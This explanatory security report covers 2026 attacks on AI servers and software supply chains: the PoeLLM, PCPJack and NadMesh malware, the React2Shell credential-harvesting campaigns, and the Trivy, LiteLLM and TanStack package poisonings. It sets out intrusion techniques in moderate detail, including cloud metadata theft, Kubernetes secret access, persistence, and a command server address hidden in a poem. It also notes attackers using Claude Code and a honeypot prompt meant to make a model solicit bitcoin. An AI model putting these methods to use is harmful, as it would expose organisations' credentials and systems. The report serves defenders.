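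There may also be few MCP servers to attack in this way. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 12,520 reachable MCP services in late April, according to The Hacker News. About 90 of them offered a tool that runs commands. The NadMesh dashboard lists 12,100 exploitable MCP services, which is hard to believe given the Censys count, and another figure on the same dashboard is 21.

PoeLLM's operator began scanning widely in May, mostly for the default network ports of LiteLLM and Gotenberg, a document-to-PDF converter unrelated to AI. When a scan found a vulnerable server, a separate machine sent that server a request that made it download the malware. The sample that Black Lotus Labs analysed used the LiteLLM flaw. Tom's Hardware notes that Lumen has not explained how the attackers entered servers running Ollama, Gotenberg or Gitea, a program for hosting source code.

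### From one server to the cluster

PCPJack's code is the most detailed example of how an intruder gets from one server to the rest. On each machine, it copies .env files, environment variables, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also searches the history of code repositories for secrets that developers have deleted, because Git keeps old versions of every file.

The worm then requests the server's temporary cloud credentials from the instance metadata service. SentinelLABS found that this step fails if the administrator enforces the newer version of AWS's metadata service, the default in modern set-ups.

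If the infected program is running in a Kubernetes pod, PCPJack uses the pod's service account token to list the other pods in the cluster and search each container for credentials. It also requests the Secrets stored in Kubernetes. This can work even when the cluster's rules forbid the search, because permission to read Secrets is separate from permission to run commands in other containers. Finally, the worm tries to start a new container with the host's files mounted in it. If Kubernetes allows that, the worm can escape its container onto the host.

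How far the worm gets this way depends on the rights an administrator has given the service account. The worm can also spread by SSH. It gathers the names of other machines from the user's connection history and tries every stolen key on each one.

Microsoft saw a similar step in a real break-in. The victim used Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, and the attacker probably entered through a flaw that bypasses its login. Because Kestra is built to run tasks, the attacker could create a workflow that opened a command shell. The victim had also given Kestra direct access to Docker, which the attacker used to list the neighbouring containers and read their environment variables without breaking into the containers themselves. Those variables may contain cloud keys and database passwords.

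### Staying on the server

NadMesh leaves three ways back into a server: an SSH key, several copies of its program, and scheduled tasks that restart it. If an administrator removes one, the others restore it. The malware also changes its file slightly with every build, so a list of known bad files will not catch the next build.

Microsoft also describes a second, quieter break-in to a server running RAGFlow, a system that lets a language model search a company's documents and stores the API keys for the model. The intruder first got the server to fetch a web address, apparently as a test. Several days later, the intruder changed RAGFlow's code so that whenever someone entered a provider's key in the settings, the program sent the intruder a copy. Microsoft could not determine which flaw allowed this.

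Such a change defeats the usual response to a leak, because if the company notices misuse of its old key and enters a new one, the attacker receives the new key too. The Hacker News gives the same warning about NadMesh and advises victims to revoke the old credentials at once but remove the malware before issuing new ones.

PoeLLM's operator put more effort into protecting the control server, which gives infected machines their orders. To keep defenders from finding the server's address and blocking it, the operator hid the address in a poem on GitHub. The malware converts four words at fixed places in the poem into the four numbers of the address. The operator edits the poem to move the botnet to a new control server, and had done so 11 times by October. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), an engineer at Black Lotus Labs says nobody would have reason to suspect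 the poem without having the malware that reads it. Three of the 12 control servers were still active when Lumen published its findings.

VoidLink, which Check Point described in January 2026, is a stealthier kind of malware. It has more than 30 modules that an operator can load as needed. It detects which large cloud provider it is running on and whether it is inside a container, collects cloud and Git credentials, and adjusts its behaviour to the security software it finds.

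Check Point also found planning documents that VoidLink's developer had left exposed. The plans covered months of work for three teams, yet a working version existed within a week, and by early December 2025 the code ran to about 88,000 lines. Check Point concluded that one person had probably written it with an AI coding agent. The difference between the planned schedule and the actual pace is good evidence for this, much better than the style of the code alone. Microsoft noticed neat structure and explanatory comments, both common in AI-written code, in several programs from its three cases, but drew no conclusion about who or what wrote the programs.

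Check Point had seen no VoidLink infections, but in February 2026 Cisco's Talos team reported victims going back to September 2025, before development began in Check Point's timeline. If Talos is right, either work on VoidLink began earlier than the documents suggest, or the first intrusions involved an older version.

### What the attackers collect

PCPJack sorts the credentials it steals using a list of patterns, one for each kind of credential. The list suggests what its author can sell or use. The largest groups are email and bulk-messaging services and cryptocurrency exchanges. The list also includes AWS, GitHub, Slack and database logins, but no AI providers. One pattern covers FTX, an exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, so the author probably reused an old list or had a language model write it.

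On the same server, SentinelLABS found a second set of tools that looks for credentials to more than 30 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, a password manager and the chat service Discord. AI keys are a small part of what the attacker was trying to collect. The two sets of tools may have different authors.

NadMesh targets AI more directly. Its programs send the operator lists of the AI models and MCP tools they find on each server, along with AWS keys, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. Of the last 100 records on the operator's dashboard, 47 contained credentials and 41 contained lists of models. Some of the models were labelled as running in the cloud. Ollama can forward requests to hosted models, so a thief who controls a small server may be able to use models far too large to run on it.

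The best-known number about NadMesh, 3,811 unique AWS keys, comes from the criminal's own dashboard. The dashboard's other figures are inconsistent. It shows 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the past 24 hours, and either 12 or 16 active machines. The key counter also counts key IDs, which are useless without their matching secrets. Some of the keys may have expired or come from researchers' decoys. XLab's sensor data confirms rapid growth, from almost no attacking addresses in late June to about 139 a day in the first week of July, but cannot confirm the number of stolen keys.

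PoeLLM's confirmed activity is mining and attacking other servers. Lumen found that the first 900 victims were linked mainly by their contact with a Russian mining service. More recently, some infected machines began trying passwords on SSH and login pages, which Black Lotus Labs regards as an early experiment. The malware can also run any command its operator sends, so the operator could read the keys on an infected gateway. Black Lotus Labs warns of credential theft and abuse of the victims' AI models, but told Kapko it was still investigating what the operator had done beyond mining and scanning.

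### What decoy servers record

Reports on successful malware give little information about how often attackers try to break in. Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark measured this with a honeypot, a decoy that has no real users and records everything sent to it. Theirs imitates Ollama but has no model behind it. A simple version gives fixed answers. A more elaborate one keeps track of each visitor for half an hour and can do basic sums or repeat a word on request. The team ran both versions at a cloud provider in Frankfurt and on the university's network, for a total of four decoys.

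In the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% only asked for information such as the software's version or the list of models. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as multiplying seven by eight, and were probably meant to check that a model was working. One address inflated the total by sending 63,690 requests, 22% of those recorded, to a single decoy.

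The real attacks are a small part of the data. Some visitors tried to exploit flaws in the way Ollama downloads models:

- 55 requests gave a file path in place of a model's name, to reach files such as AWS credentials and SSH keys.
- 10 requests gave an internal address, in some cases that of the instance metadata service.

Together, these make up about one request in 4,500. Other visitors hid mining software in the instructions for creating a new model. In 27 requests, someone tried to change a model's instructions so it would ask for a bitcoin donation. One visitor using a Russian internet provider tried a series of attacks labelled with CVE numbers, some of which do not exist or belong to other vulnerabilities.

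The 79% may not be harmless, because a scan is often the first step of an attack. The decoys could not show what an attacker would do after getting in, because there was nothing to get into. Only 8% of the addresses visited all four decoys, which suggests either that few groups scan the whole internet for Ollama or that groups split the work across many addresses.

Akamai, which sells security services, analysed malware that runs after a break-in through Ollama. The malware starts a cryptocurrency miner under a name that resembles part of the Linux kernel, and limits it to half of the processor so that the owner is less likely to notice. Every 15 minutes, it restarts the miner if someone has stopped it. The malware can also run commands with the same permissions as Ollama, so the attacker could read any secret that Ollama can.

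### How much of this is about AI?

The best evidence that some attackers want AI assets is that they wrote code that would be useless anywhere else. The intruder who modified RAGFlow made it copy providers' keys as users entered them, and installed no miner. Microsoft says its three cases shared the same objectives, including making money from the victims' computing power, but that objective does not fit the RAGFlow case. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers' program contained the names of the database tables where the gateway stores its models and keys. NadMesh's lists of models and tools also took deliberate work.

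XMRig, the miner in PoeLLM and several of the other attacks, mostly mines Monero, whose designers chose a type of computation that suits ordinary processors. An attacker who runs it on an AI server is using processors that any web server also has, and may leave the expensive GPUs idle. Some criminals do want the GPUs. The Hacker News describes an April campaign, discovered by Censys, that took over exposed copies of ComfyUI to mine two currencies and resell the servers as proxies.

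PoeLLM's operator may not be seeking out AI servers in particular. According to TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*, Black Lotus Labs told The Register that PoeLLM stood out for attacking several AI services at once, and most of its victims appear to run LiteLLM or Ollama. But the operator scanned for LiteLLM and had a working attack on it, so LiteLLM users would be among the victims whether or not the operator was interested in AI. Hundreds of victims run a PDF converter or a code host, which suggests that the operator will take any server that is easy to enter.

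Most of these attackers probably see AI software as a new supply of badly protected Linux servers. Teams install it quickly, open it to the internet so that colleagues can use it, and are slow to update it. NadMesh and the RAGFlow intruder show that a smaller group has started to look for what only AI servers have. However, the owner of a hijacked gateway cannot assume that attackers who want to mine cryptocurrency will leave its keys alone. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attackers copied the keys before they prepared the server for mining.

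## What was found in the hauls of mass server break-ins?

Many ordinary websites also hold AI keys because they send requests to a commercial model. At least three times in 2026, researchers obtained attackers' records of mass break-ins at such sites. These records show what the attackers got, not just what their malware was written to find.

All three campaigns used React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), the web software flaw that the PCPJack worm also exploits. React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, let a visitor's browser send packaged data to functions on the server, and vulnerable versions unpack that data without checking it properly. An attacker can therefore run programs on the server with a single web request, without logging in. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)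 vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025). The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and fixes have been available since December 2025, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026).

### Why a website's server holds so many keys

An online shop's server may need to look up products in a database, charge a card, send a receipt and pass a customer's question to a language model. Other companies often run these services, and each requires a credential. Visitors can read anything the site sends to their browsers, so developers keep the credentials on the server. Next.js, a widely used framework built on React, supports this by giving the browser only the environment variables that the developer has marked as public.

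This protects the keys from visitors, but it also gives one program access to all of them. React2Shell lets an attacker run code inside that program and read the keys without needing a second flaw.

### UAT-10608 and the open control panel

Cisco Talos, the research team of a company that sells security products, tracks one of the campaigns as UAT-10608. After each break-in, a script copied environment variables, SSH keys, command history and Kubernetes tokens, requested temporary cloud credentials, and sent everything to the attackers' server. The attackers could browse the stolen data in a web application called NEXUS Listener, which listed each victim and counted the credentials by type.

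Most copies of NEXUS Listener required a password, but the attackers had left at least one open, and Cisco Talos obtained its data. That copy had recorded 766 compromised servers in 24 hours.

| Found on the server | Servers (approximate) | Share of the 766 |
|---|---|---|
| Database credentials | 701 | 91.5% |
| SSH private keys | 599 | 78.2% |
| Command history | 245 | 32.0% |
| AWS credentials | 196 | 25.6% |
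| Live keys for Stripe, a payment processor | 87 | 11.4% |
| GitHub tokens | 66 | 8.6% |

One server can appear in several rows, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table has no row for AI keys because Cisco Talos published no count of them. It found keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia's model service and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models.

The SSH keys are probably the most serious loss for the victims. A private key gives access to every other machine that accepts it, and it keeps working after the owner has repaired the website and changed its database password. The AWS figure is harder to interpret because the script looked for both permanent keys and temporary credentials, so some of the 196 servers may have yielded only credentials that had expired by the next day.

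### Bissa scanner and its archive of .env files

The operator of another campaign left a working server exposed. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes more than 13,000 files on it, including logs of break-ins, stolen business records and transcripts of the operator's sessions with Claude Code. The logs contain over 900 confirmed break-ins. The operator had scanned millions of addresses, so fewer than one in a thousand attempts succeeded.

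The scanner packed victims' .env files into archives and uploaded them to a commercial storage service. The archives from 10 to 21 April 2026 have over 65,000 entries but, because the scanner uploaded many files more than once, only 30,000 or so distinct file names. That is still a lot for 900 victims, an average of more than 30 files each. A company may keep a separate .env file for every project and every test version of its site, or the list of confirmed break-ins may be incomplete.

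The operator opened the first storage account for this purpose in September 2025, before Davidson reported React2Shell. Investigators could not recover anything from that account or its November replacement.

Credentials for AI providers were the largest single category stolen, according to The DFIR Report, which lists nine providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. However, the operator put the most work into other victims, mainly financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. The operator had gathered access tokens for bank data, US tax records and social security numbers from a tax advice firm. The server also held payroll and supplier records from two other companies, but the investigators could not establish how the attacker got into those companies.

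### React2Keys

CloudSEK, which sells monitoring of stolen data and exposed systems, disclosed the largest of the three hauls on 30 November 2026 in *React2Keys*. Its researchers recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data and a toolkit of more than 900,000 files, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. The records cover 9 to 19 November and more than 19,000 servers.

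Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026) reports that the figure of 19,000 servers comes from the attacker's own list. This is better evidence than the counters on NadMesh's dashboard, because the researchers also had the log of what the attacker took. CloudSEK connects the campaign with just over 400 organisations, which would be nearly 50 servers each. CloudSEK may have identified the owners of only some servers. Some entries may also be containers, since a busy website often runs in many containers at once, each of which can have its own name.

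The attacker went beyond the first server. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) reports that the malware used stolen passwords to open the victims' databases, copied code repositories, and used a stolen GitHub token to search all of an organisation's code for more secrets. The malware also reached a secrets manager, presumably with the credential that the website used to fetch its keys.

TechRadar gives the number of secrets in each of CloudSEK's eight categories. The shares below are calculated from those numbers.

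| Category | Examples | Secrets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application secrets | Tokens and keys specific to one application | 20,636 | 38.1% |
| Authentication | Session secrets, sign-in tokens | 9,581 | 17.7% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, MySQL, MongoDB, Redis | 7,778 | 14.4% |
| Cloud | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Cloudflare, Vercel | 7,777 | 14.4% |
| Communication | Slack, Telegram, Twilio, email services | 3,100 | 5.7% |
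| AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini, Groq | 2,989 | 5.5% |
| Payments | Stripe, Razorpay, PayPal | 2,091 | 3.9% |
| Software development | GitHub, GitLab, npm | 166 | 0.3% |
| **Total** | | **54,118** | **100%** |

### What the shares can show about aims

The malware took every secret it could find, so the shares in this table mainly reflect what websites store rather than the attacker's interest in AI. Most sites need a database password and a secret for signing their users' sessions, but far fewer call a language model. With the same malware, the share for AI keys would have been 5.5% even if the attacker had wanted only those keys.

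For the same reason, Bissa's large number of AI credentials is weak evidence that its operator was looking for them. The operator's choice of which victims to pursue further is better evidence, and it suggests the target was financial data.

The shares also don't reflect how useful each credential is to an attacker. One cloud key with broad rights may open a company's whole account, while hundreds of application secrets may each protect one small feature. The 166 software-development credentials are the smallest group, but one of them could let an attacker publish a tampered package to thousands of other companies. Many of the secrets may be expired, duplicated or restricted to a test system.

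The table shows that web servers are a good place to find AI keys. The 2,989 AI credentials amount to about one for every six servers, compared with one working AI key for every 245 infected computers in Okta's sample of stealer logs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Okta counted only working keys, while the React2Keys total may include dead ones and also covers login tokens. But if only one in ten of the React2Keys credentials worked, a server would still be nearly four times as likely as a computer in Okta's sample to yield a working credential, assuming no server held more than one.

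### How the attackers sorted what they stole

When someone steals 50,000 secrets in ten days, most of the secrets are worth little, and trying them by hand would take too long. The buyer of a large batch of stealer logs has the same problem.

The React2Keys attacker's software estimated how much money each credential might bring in, then tested it, according to Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026). It sent requests to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models to find out which keys still worked, what they allowed and what their usage limits were. It also checked whether stolen accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges could make trades or withdraw money. According to TechRadar, the attacker sorted the results into seven groups, using criteria such as whether a credential worked and how much credit remained. The attacker kept working AI keys that had run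 out of credit, in case their owners topped them up.

This testing is better evidence of the attacker's aims than the table is. The attacker wanted working AI accounts, along with anything else they could turn into money or computing power.

Bissa's operator used a simpler system, in which the scanner sent a one-line summary of each successful break-in to a private Telegram chat. The summary covered who the victim was, what rights the malware had, which cloud the server ran in and what secrets it could reach. The chat's only members were the bot and one person, who could use the summaries to pick the most promising victims out of hundreds. The scanner also scored each hit.

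### How much of this needed AI?

CloudSEK calls React2Keys "AI-powered", and TechRadar describes AI agents that found targets and stole, checked and ranked credentials. Conventional software could have done much of this. The attacker found targets through Certificate Transparency logs, which are public registers of the certificates that let websites offer encrypted connections. The logs are meant to help people spot fraudulent certificates, but they also reveal the name of almost every site that gets a certificate. The attacker's software checked six logs every three minutes, so it could probe a new site within minutes of its launch. A short program with a timer can check the logs this often, and another can test whether a key works.

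A site also appears in the registers each time it renews its certificate, so this method would have found old, neglected websites as well as new ones. That may help explain why it found so many servers that lacked an eleven-month-old fix.

AI would be more useful for judging what an unfamiliar secret gives access to and how much it might be worth, or for rewriting the malware when something failed. The published accounts of React2Keys do not separate decisions made by a model from those made by a fixed rule, so it is unclear how much slower the campaign would have been without AI.

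The evidence on Bissa is more precise because investigators had the operator's transcripts. The operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, work out why it missed some targets, review its test results and document it well enough to rebuild parts of it. OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose files an infostealer took in an earlier case, ran on the same server and was connected to Telegram. A DFIR Report team member told iTnews that Claude was a development and troubleshooting assistant, and that Bissa's own software did the scanning and the break-ins. The targets came from ready-made lists the operator downloaded.

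The same person judged the operator neither unsophisticated nor top-tier. An assistant that explains and repairs code may help someone at that level keep a scanner running for months rather than an afternoon. The investigators did not have the operator's prompts, so they could not tell whether the operator had tricked Claude into helping.

### Victims' accounts paid for more attacks

The React2Keys attacker also used stolen accounts to run the campaign. According to TechRadar, these included paid accounts for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google Gemini, OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. With stolen Claude Code tokens, the attacker could use Anthropic's coding assistant while the subscribers paid. The attacker also used stolen cloud credentials to run extra servers at the victims' expense. These servers scanned for more vulnerable websites, and the attacker already had a list of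 1.48 million further targets.

The attacker even borrowed the means of communication. Of nine working Telegram bots that CloudSEK found in the operation, eight belonged to victims.

CloudSEK has not given a figure for this spending, so TechRadar's statement that victims paid for most of the campaign is hard to check. Scanning websites is cheap, and the attacker might have managed without the stolen servers. But using victims' cloud accounts also leads investigators to the victims first, and the attacker loses nothing if a provider closes an account.

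The malware added the attacker's SSH key to compromised servers, so installing the fix does not remove the attacker's access, as in Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

### Three hauls, three ways of counting

| | UAT-10608 | Bissa scanner | React2Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Cisco Talos | The DFIR Report | CloudSEK |
| Where the records came from | An open control panel | An exposed server and its storage archives | The attacker's log and toolkit |
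| Period | 24 hours | .env archives from 10 to 21 April 2026 | 9 to 19 November 2026 |
| Victims | 766 servers | Over 900 confirmed break-ins | Over 19,000 servers |
| What was counted | Servers holding each type of secret | Names of .env files, over 30,000 | Individual secrets, 54,118 |
| AI credentials | Present, no count published | Largest category | 2,989 |

The rise in victim counts from left to right doesn't show that such attacks grew 25-fold. The 766 servers come from a single day and one of several copies of a control panel. At that pace, that copy would have passed 7,600 servers in ten days, although the pace would probably have slowed because attackers usually find the easiest victims first. The 900 break-ins are those that one operator's software had marked as confirmed.

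The types of secret are also hard to compare, because one set of percentages is based on servers and the other on secrets. AWS credentials turned up on 25.6% of the UAT-10608 servers, while all cloud credentials together make up 14.4% of the React2Keys secrets. If every server held ten secrets and one of them was an AWS key, the first method would give 100% and the second 10%.

Other attackers have used the same flaw. SOCRadar's *Chinese Cybercrime Infrastructure* describes an operation that steals AI keys, Stripe credentials and database secrets, then tests them immediately. VPN Central's *Suspected DPRK-linked intrusions hit crypto firms, steal cloud secrets* covers break-ins at cryptocurrency companies by attackers with suspected links to North Korea.

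Several attackers may also have stolen from the same server. Kino and Yano (2026), in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, describe a case where more than one group exploited the flaw, and warn that a defaced website may hide a more serious intrusion. Adding up the three hauls could therefore count some victims twice, and a company that finds one intruder's SSH key on its server still has to look for other intruders.

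## How did poisoned software packages lead to breaches at AI companies?

A supply-chain attack on a popular software package can reach thousands of machines with less effort than the React2Keys attack, in which the attacker had to find and break into servers one by one. A Python program that calls a language model may use dozens of free packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python, and JavaScript programs rely on a similar registry, npm. Anyone who can publish a new version of one of these packages can run code on the computers that install it.

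In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used credentials stolen through one poisoned program to poison the next. The group was already known for breaking into badly configured Docker, Kubernetes, Ray and Redis servers, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The PCPJack worm later attacked much the same services, deleting TeamPCP's tools as it spread.

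### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The first program was Trivy, a free scanner made by Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it on a build server, a machine that automatically tests each code change and packages new releases. Build servers often hold the credentials for publishing releases, and a malicious scanner running there may be able to read those credentials.

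In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and stole a powerful access token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, to point to malicious code. Projects set to use an old version by its label then received the malware without any change to their own settings.

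The malware ran before the genuine scan, so users still saw the results they expected. On GitHub's own build servers, the malware searched the build program's memory for secrets. On other build servers, it looked in more than 50 places where credentials are often stored. Aqua Security removed the malicious versions from its distribution channels about three hours after the attack began, but it lists one component as exposed until the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal code public. Aqua Security found no sign that they had reached its commercial products, which it builds separately.

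LiteLLM, the AI gateway, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses in their company's build process. The process did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it could receive a malicious one. All steps shared an environment, which gave Trivy access to secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets included a long-lived PyPI credential, stored in an environment variable.

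With that credential, the attackers could upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Endor Labs found 12 lines in the published package that were not in the source on GitHub. If the attackers stole the credential on 19 March, it still worked five days later.

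The malware in Trivy is labeled "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", but Aqua Security notes that the label could be meant to mislead investigators. Endor Labs had stronger evidence linking the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP. The malware used the same control domain, file names and name for the archive of stolen data as TeamPCP's earlier attacks. An imitator could copy the names from published reports, but would gain little by connecting infected machines to a domain that TeamPCP controlled.

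### What the two versions did

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. These releases were unrelated to the flaw in LiteLLM's server that attackers exploited later in the year.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing 1.82.8 was enough. This version added a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, normally to locate other libraries, but which can also contain code. Starting any Python program in that installation would therefore launch the stealer, even if the program did not use LiteLLM.

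The stealer looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Willison's longer list includes command histories and nine kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Neither list has a target specific to AI, but the environment variables on a machine that uses LiteLLM may well include keys for several AI providers.

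The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. In a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to spread to the other servers by starting pods with extensive rights. It also installed a backdoor that contacted the attackers every 50 minutes for further programs. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed the backdoor.

The malware did not reach users of LiteLLM's official Docker image because the image uses fixed versions of its dependencies and did not take LiteLLM from the poisoned PyPI packages. A company that built its own image that day using the latest version of LiteLLM could still have included the malware.

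Some victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, about 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. A developer who installed one of these packages, such as a framework for AI agents, could have received the stealer with it.

### How long were the packages available?

Published accounts range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, partly because they measure different things.

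| Source | Duration | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Upload to quarantine |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | The period for which it counted downloads |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Upload to quarantine |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | Upload to quarantine |
| LiteLLM | 5 hours 21 minutes | The period in which it told users they might be affected |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best source for how long the poisoned packages were available, since PyPI quarantined them itself and its servers recorded the downloads. The first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the packages a little over an hour later. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives a fairly close estimate. LiteLLM gives a longer period that ends at 16:00 UTC, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the files. Reports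 of five hours probably come from this longer period, but the quarantine had ended the exposure well before 16:00.

The number of downloads also makes a 40-minute exposure very unlikely. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would be nearly 3,000 per minute over 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that people normally install all versions of LiteLLM combined about 1,700 times per minute. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the malicious downloads average about 780 per minute, or 46% of the usual traffic, which is a plausible share for users who had not pinned a specific version. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, a figure Willison (2026) also reports. That is a similar rate, so the count seems to cover only part of the exposure.

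The number of victims is much less certain, because a build server may download the same package many times a day, while a company may download it once and distribute it to hundreds of machines. Some reports give an unconfirmed figure of 500,000, which some take to mean stolen credentials and others infected machines. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM gives such a figure in its account. Half a million machines would mean more than four for every download, which seems high. Half a million credentials is easier to believe, because one machine can hold dozens, but there is no public data to check it against.

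The Trivy compromise had other victims besides LiteLLM. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the compromise affected more than 1,000 companies' online software environments, and that the EU's cybersecurity service linked a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. About a week after the LiteLLM attack, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen Mercor's data.

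Mercor confirmed that it had suffered a security breach and was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. It did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$.

Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These sources may not be independent, since the filings could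 repeat the hackers' claims. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some genuine data, but they don't establish that it had four terabytes.

The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The first class action was filed on 1 April, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor, reports at least seven.

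Meta was concerned instead about the secrecy of its training methods. It paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which draws on reporting by Wired. A company that produces training data has to know which examples its customers want, how contractors should label them and what counts as a good answer. Those instructions can reveal which abilities an AI developer is trying to improve and how. A rival with enough money can commission its own data, but without the instructions it would have to find out by experiment which data are worth buying. Because Mercor works for several competing developers, one breach could expose all of their methods. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Nobody has confirmed publicly which customers' methods, if any, were in the stolen data.

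It is also unclear whether Lapsus$ reached Mercor's data through LiteLLM and, if so, how. The stealer was built to collect credentials, not terabytes of video. Even at a steady gigabit per second, copying four terabytes would take about nine hours. If the data came out through this route, someone probably used the stolen credentials to log in to Mercor's storage and copied the files separately. That person could have belonged to TeamPCP or received the credentials from it. Researchers at the security company Wiz think that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. But Nolan points out that Lapsus$ is known for tricking people into giving up their logins, so it could also have entered Mercor by a separate route. Mercor's confirmation that LiteLLM affected it doesn't show which route Lapsus$ used.

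### How TanStack's own release process published malware

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, without needing a stored publishing credential. TanStack is a set of free libraries for building websites, which its developers publish on npm. TanStack's Tanner Linsley explained how the attack happened in a detailed account, available in traeai's *Postmortem* (2026).

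Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. One of TanStack's automatic checks built proposed code on a GitHub server to measure how large the libraries would be with the change. GitHub normally requires a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code, but TanStack had set up this check in a way that skipped the approval. The attacker submitted a change containing malware, and the check ran it.

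The check had few permissions, but it could write to a cache of downloaded libraries, which saves time on later builds. TanStack's release process used the same cache. The malware put altered files there under the name the release process would look up. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposal with one that changed nothing and closed it. The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours, until a maintainer approved someone else's legitimate change and started the release process.

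TanStack published to npm using a short-lived token that GitHub issued during each release, so it kept no permanent npm password on its build server. The malware loaded from the cache, took this token from the build program's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. TanStack's tests failed, so the official publishing step never ran. A second approved change started the process again, so each package had two malicious versions.

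The Hacker News (2026) quotes TanStack as saying that no maintainer had been phished or had a password or token stolen from their account. The malware was already running on the server when GitHub issued a short-lived token, so the token's short life gave no protection.

An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes after the second batch. Linsley considers this partly luck, because the malware broke TanStack's tests, which made it easier to notice. TanStack had no alert of its own. It also could not delete most of the packages, because npm does not let developers remove a package that others depend on. It had to wait for npm's staff to remove them.

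The malware, called Mini Shai-Hulud, was also a worm. On each infected machine, it collected cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, SSH keys, and GitHub and npm tokens. It then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software. CyberInsider (2026) reports that researchers found the malware could stay active through Visual Studio Code, a code editor, and Claude Code.

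TeamPCP claimed the attack. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, told The Hacker News that the malware used a block of internet addresses that had also appeared in the group's LiteLLM and Trivy attacks. Later attacks with this worm will be harder to attribute because TeamPCP has given the worm away and offered $1,000 in a contest to compromise packages with it.

### Two devices at OpenAI

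Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded one of the malicious TanStack packages. Two days after the attack, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had accessed a few of the internal source code repositories these employees could open. OpenAI said the malware sent out "only limited credential material" from those repositories, and no other information or code.

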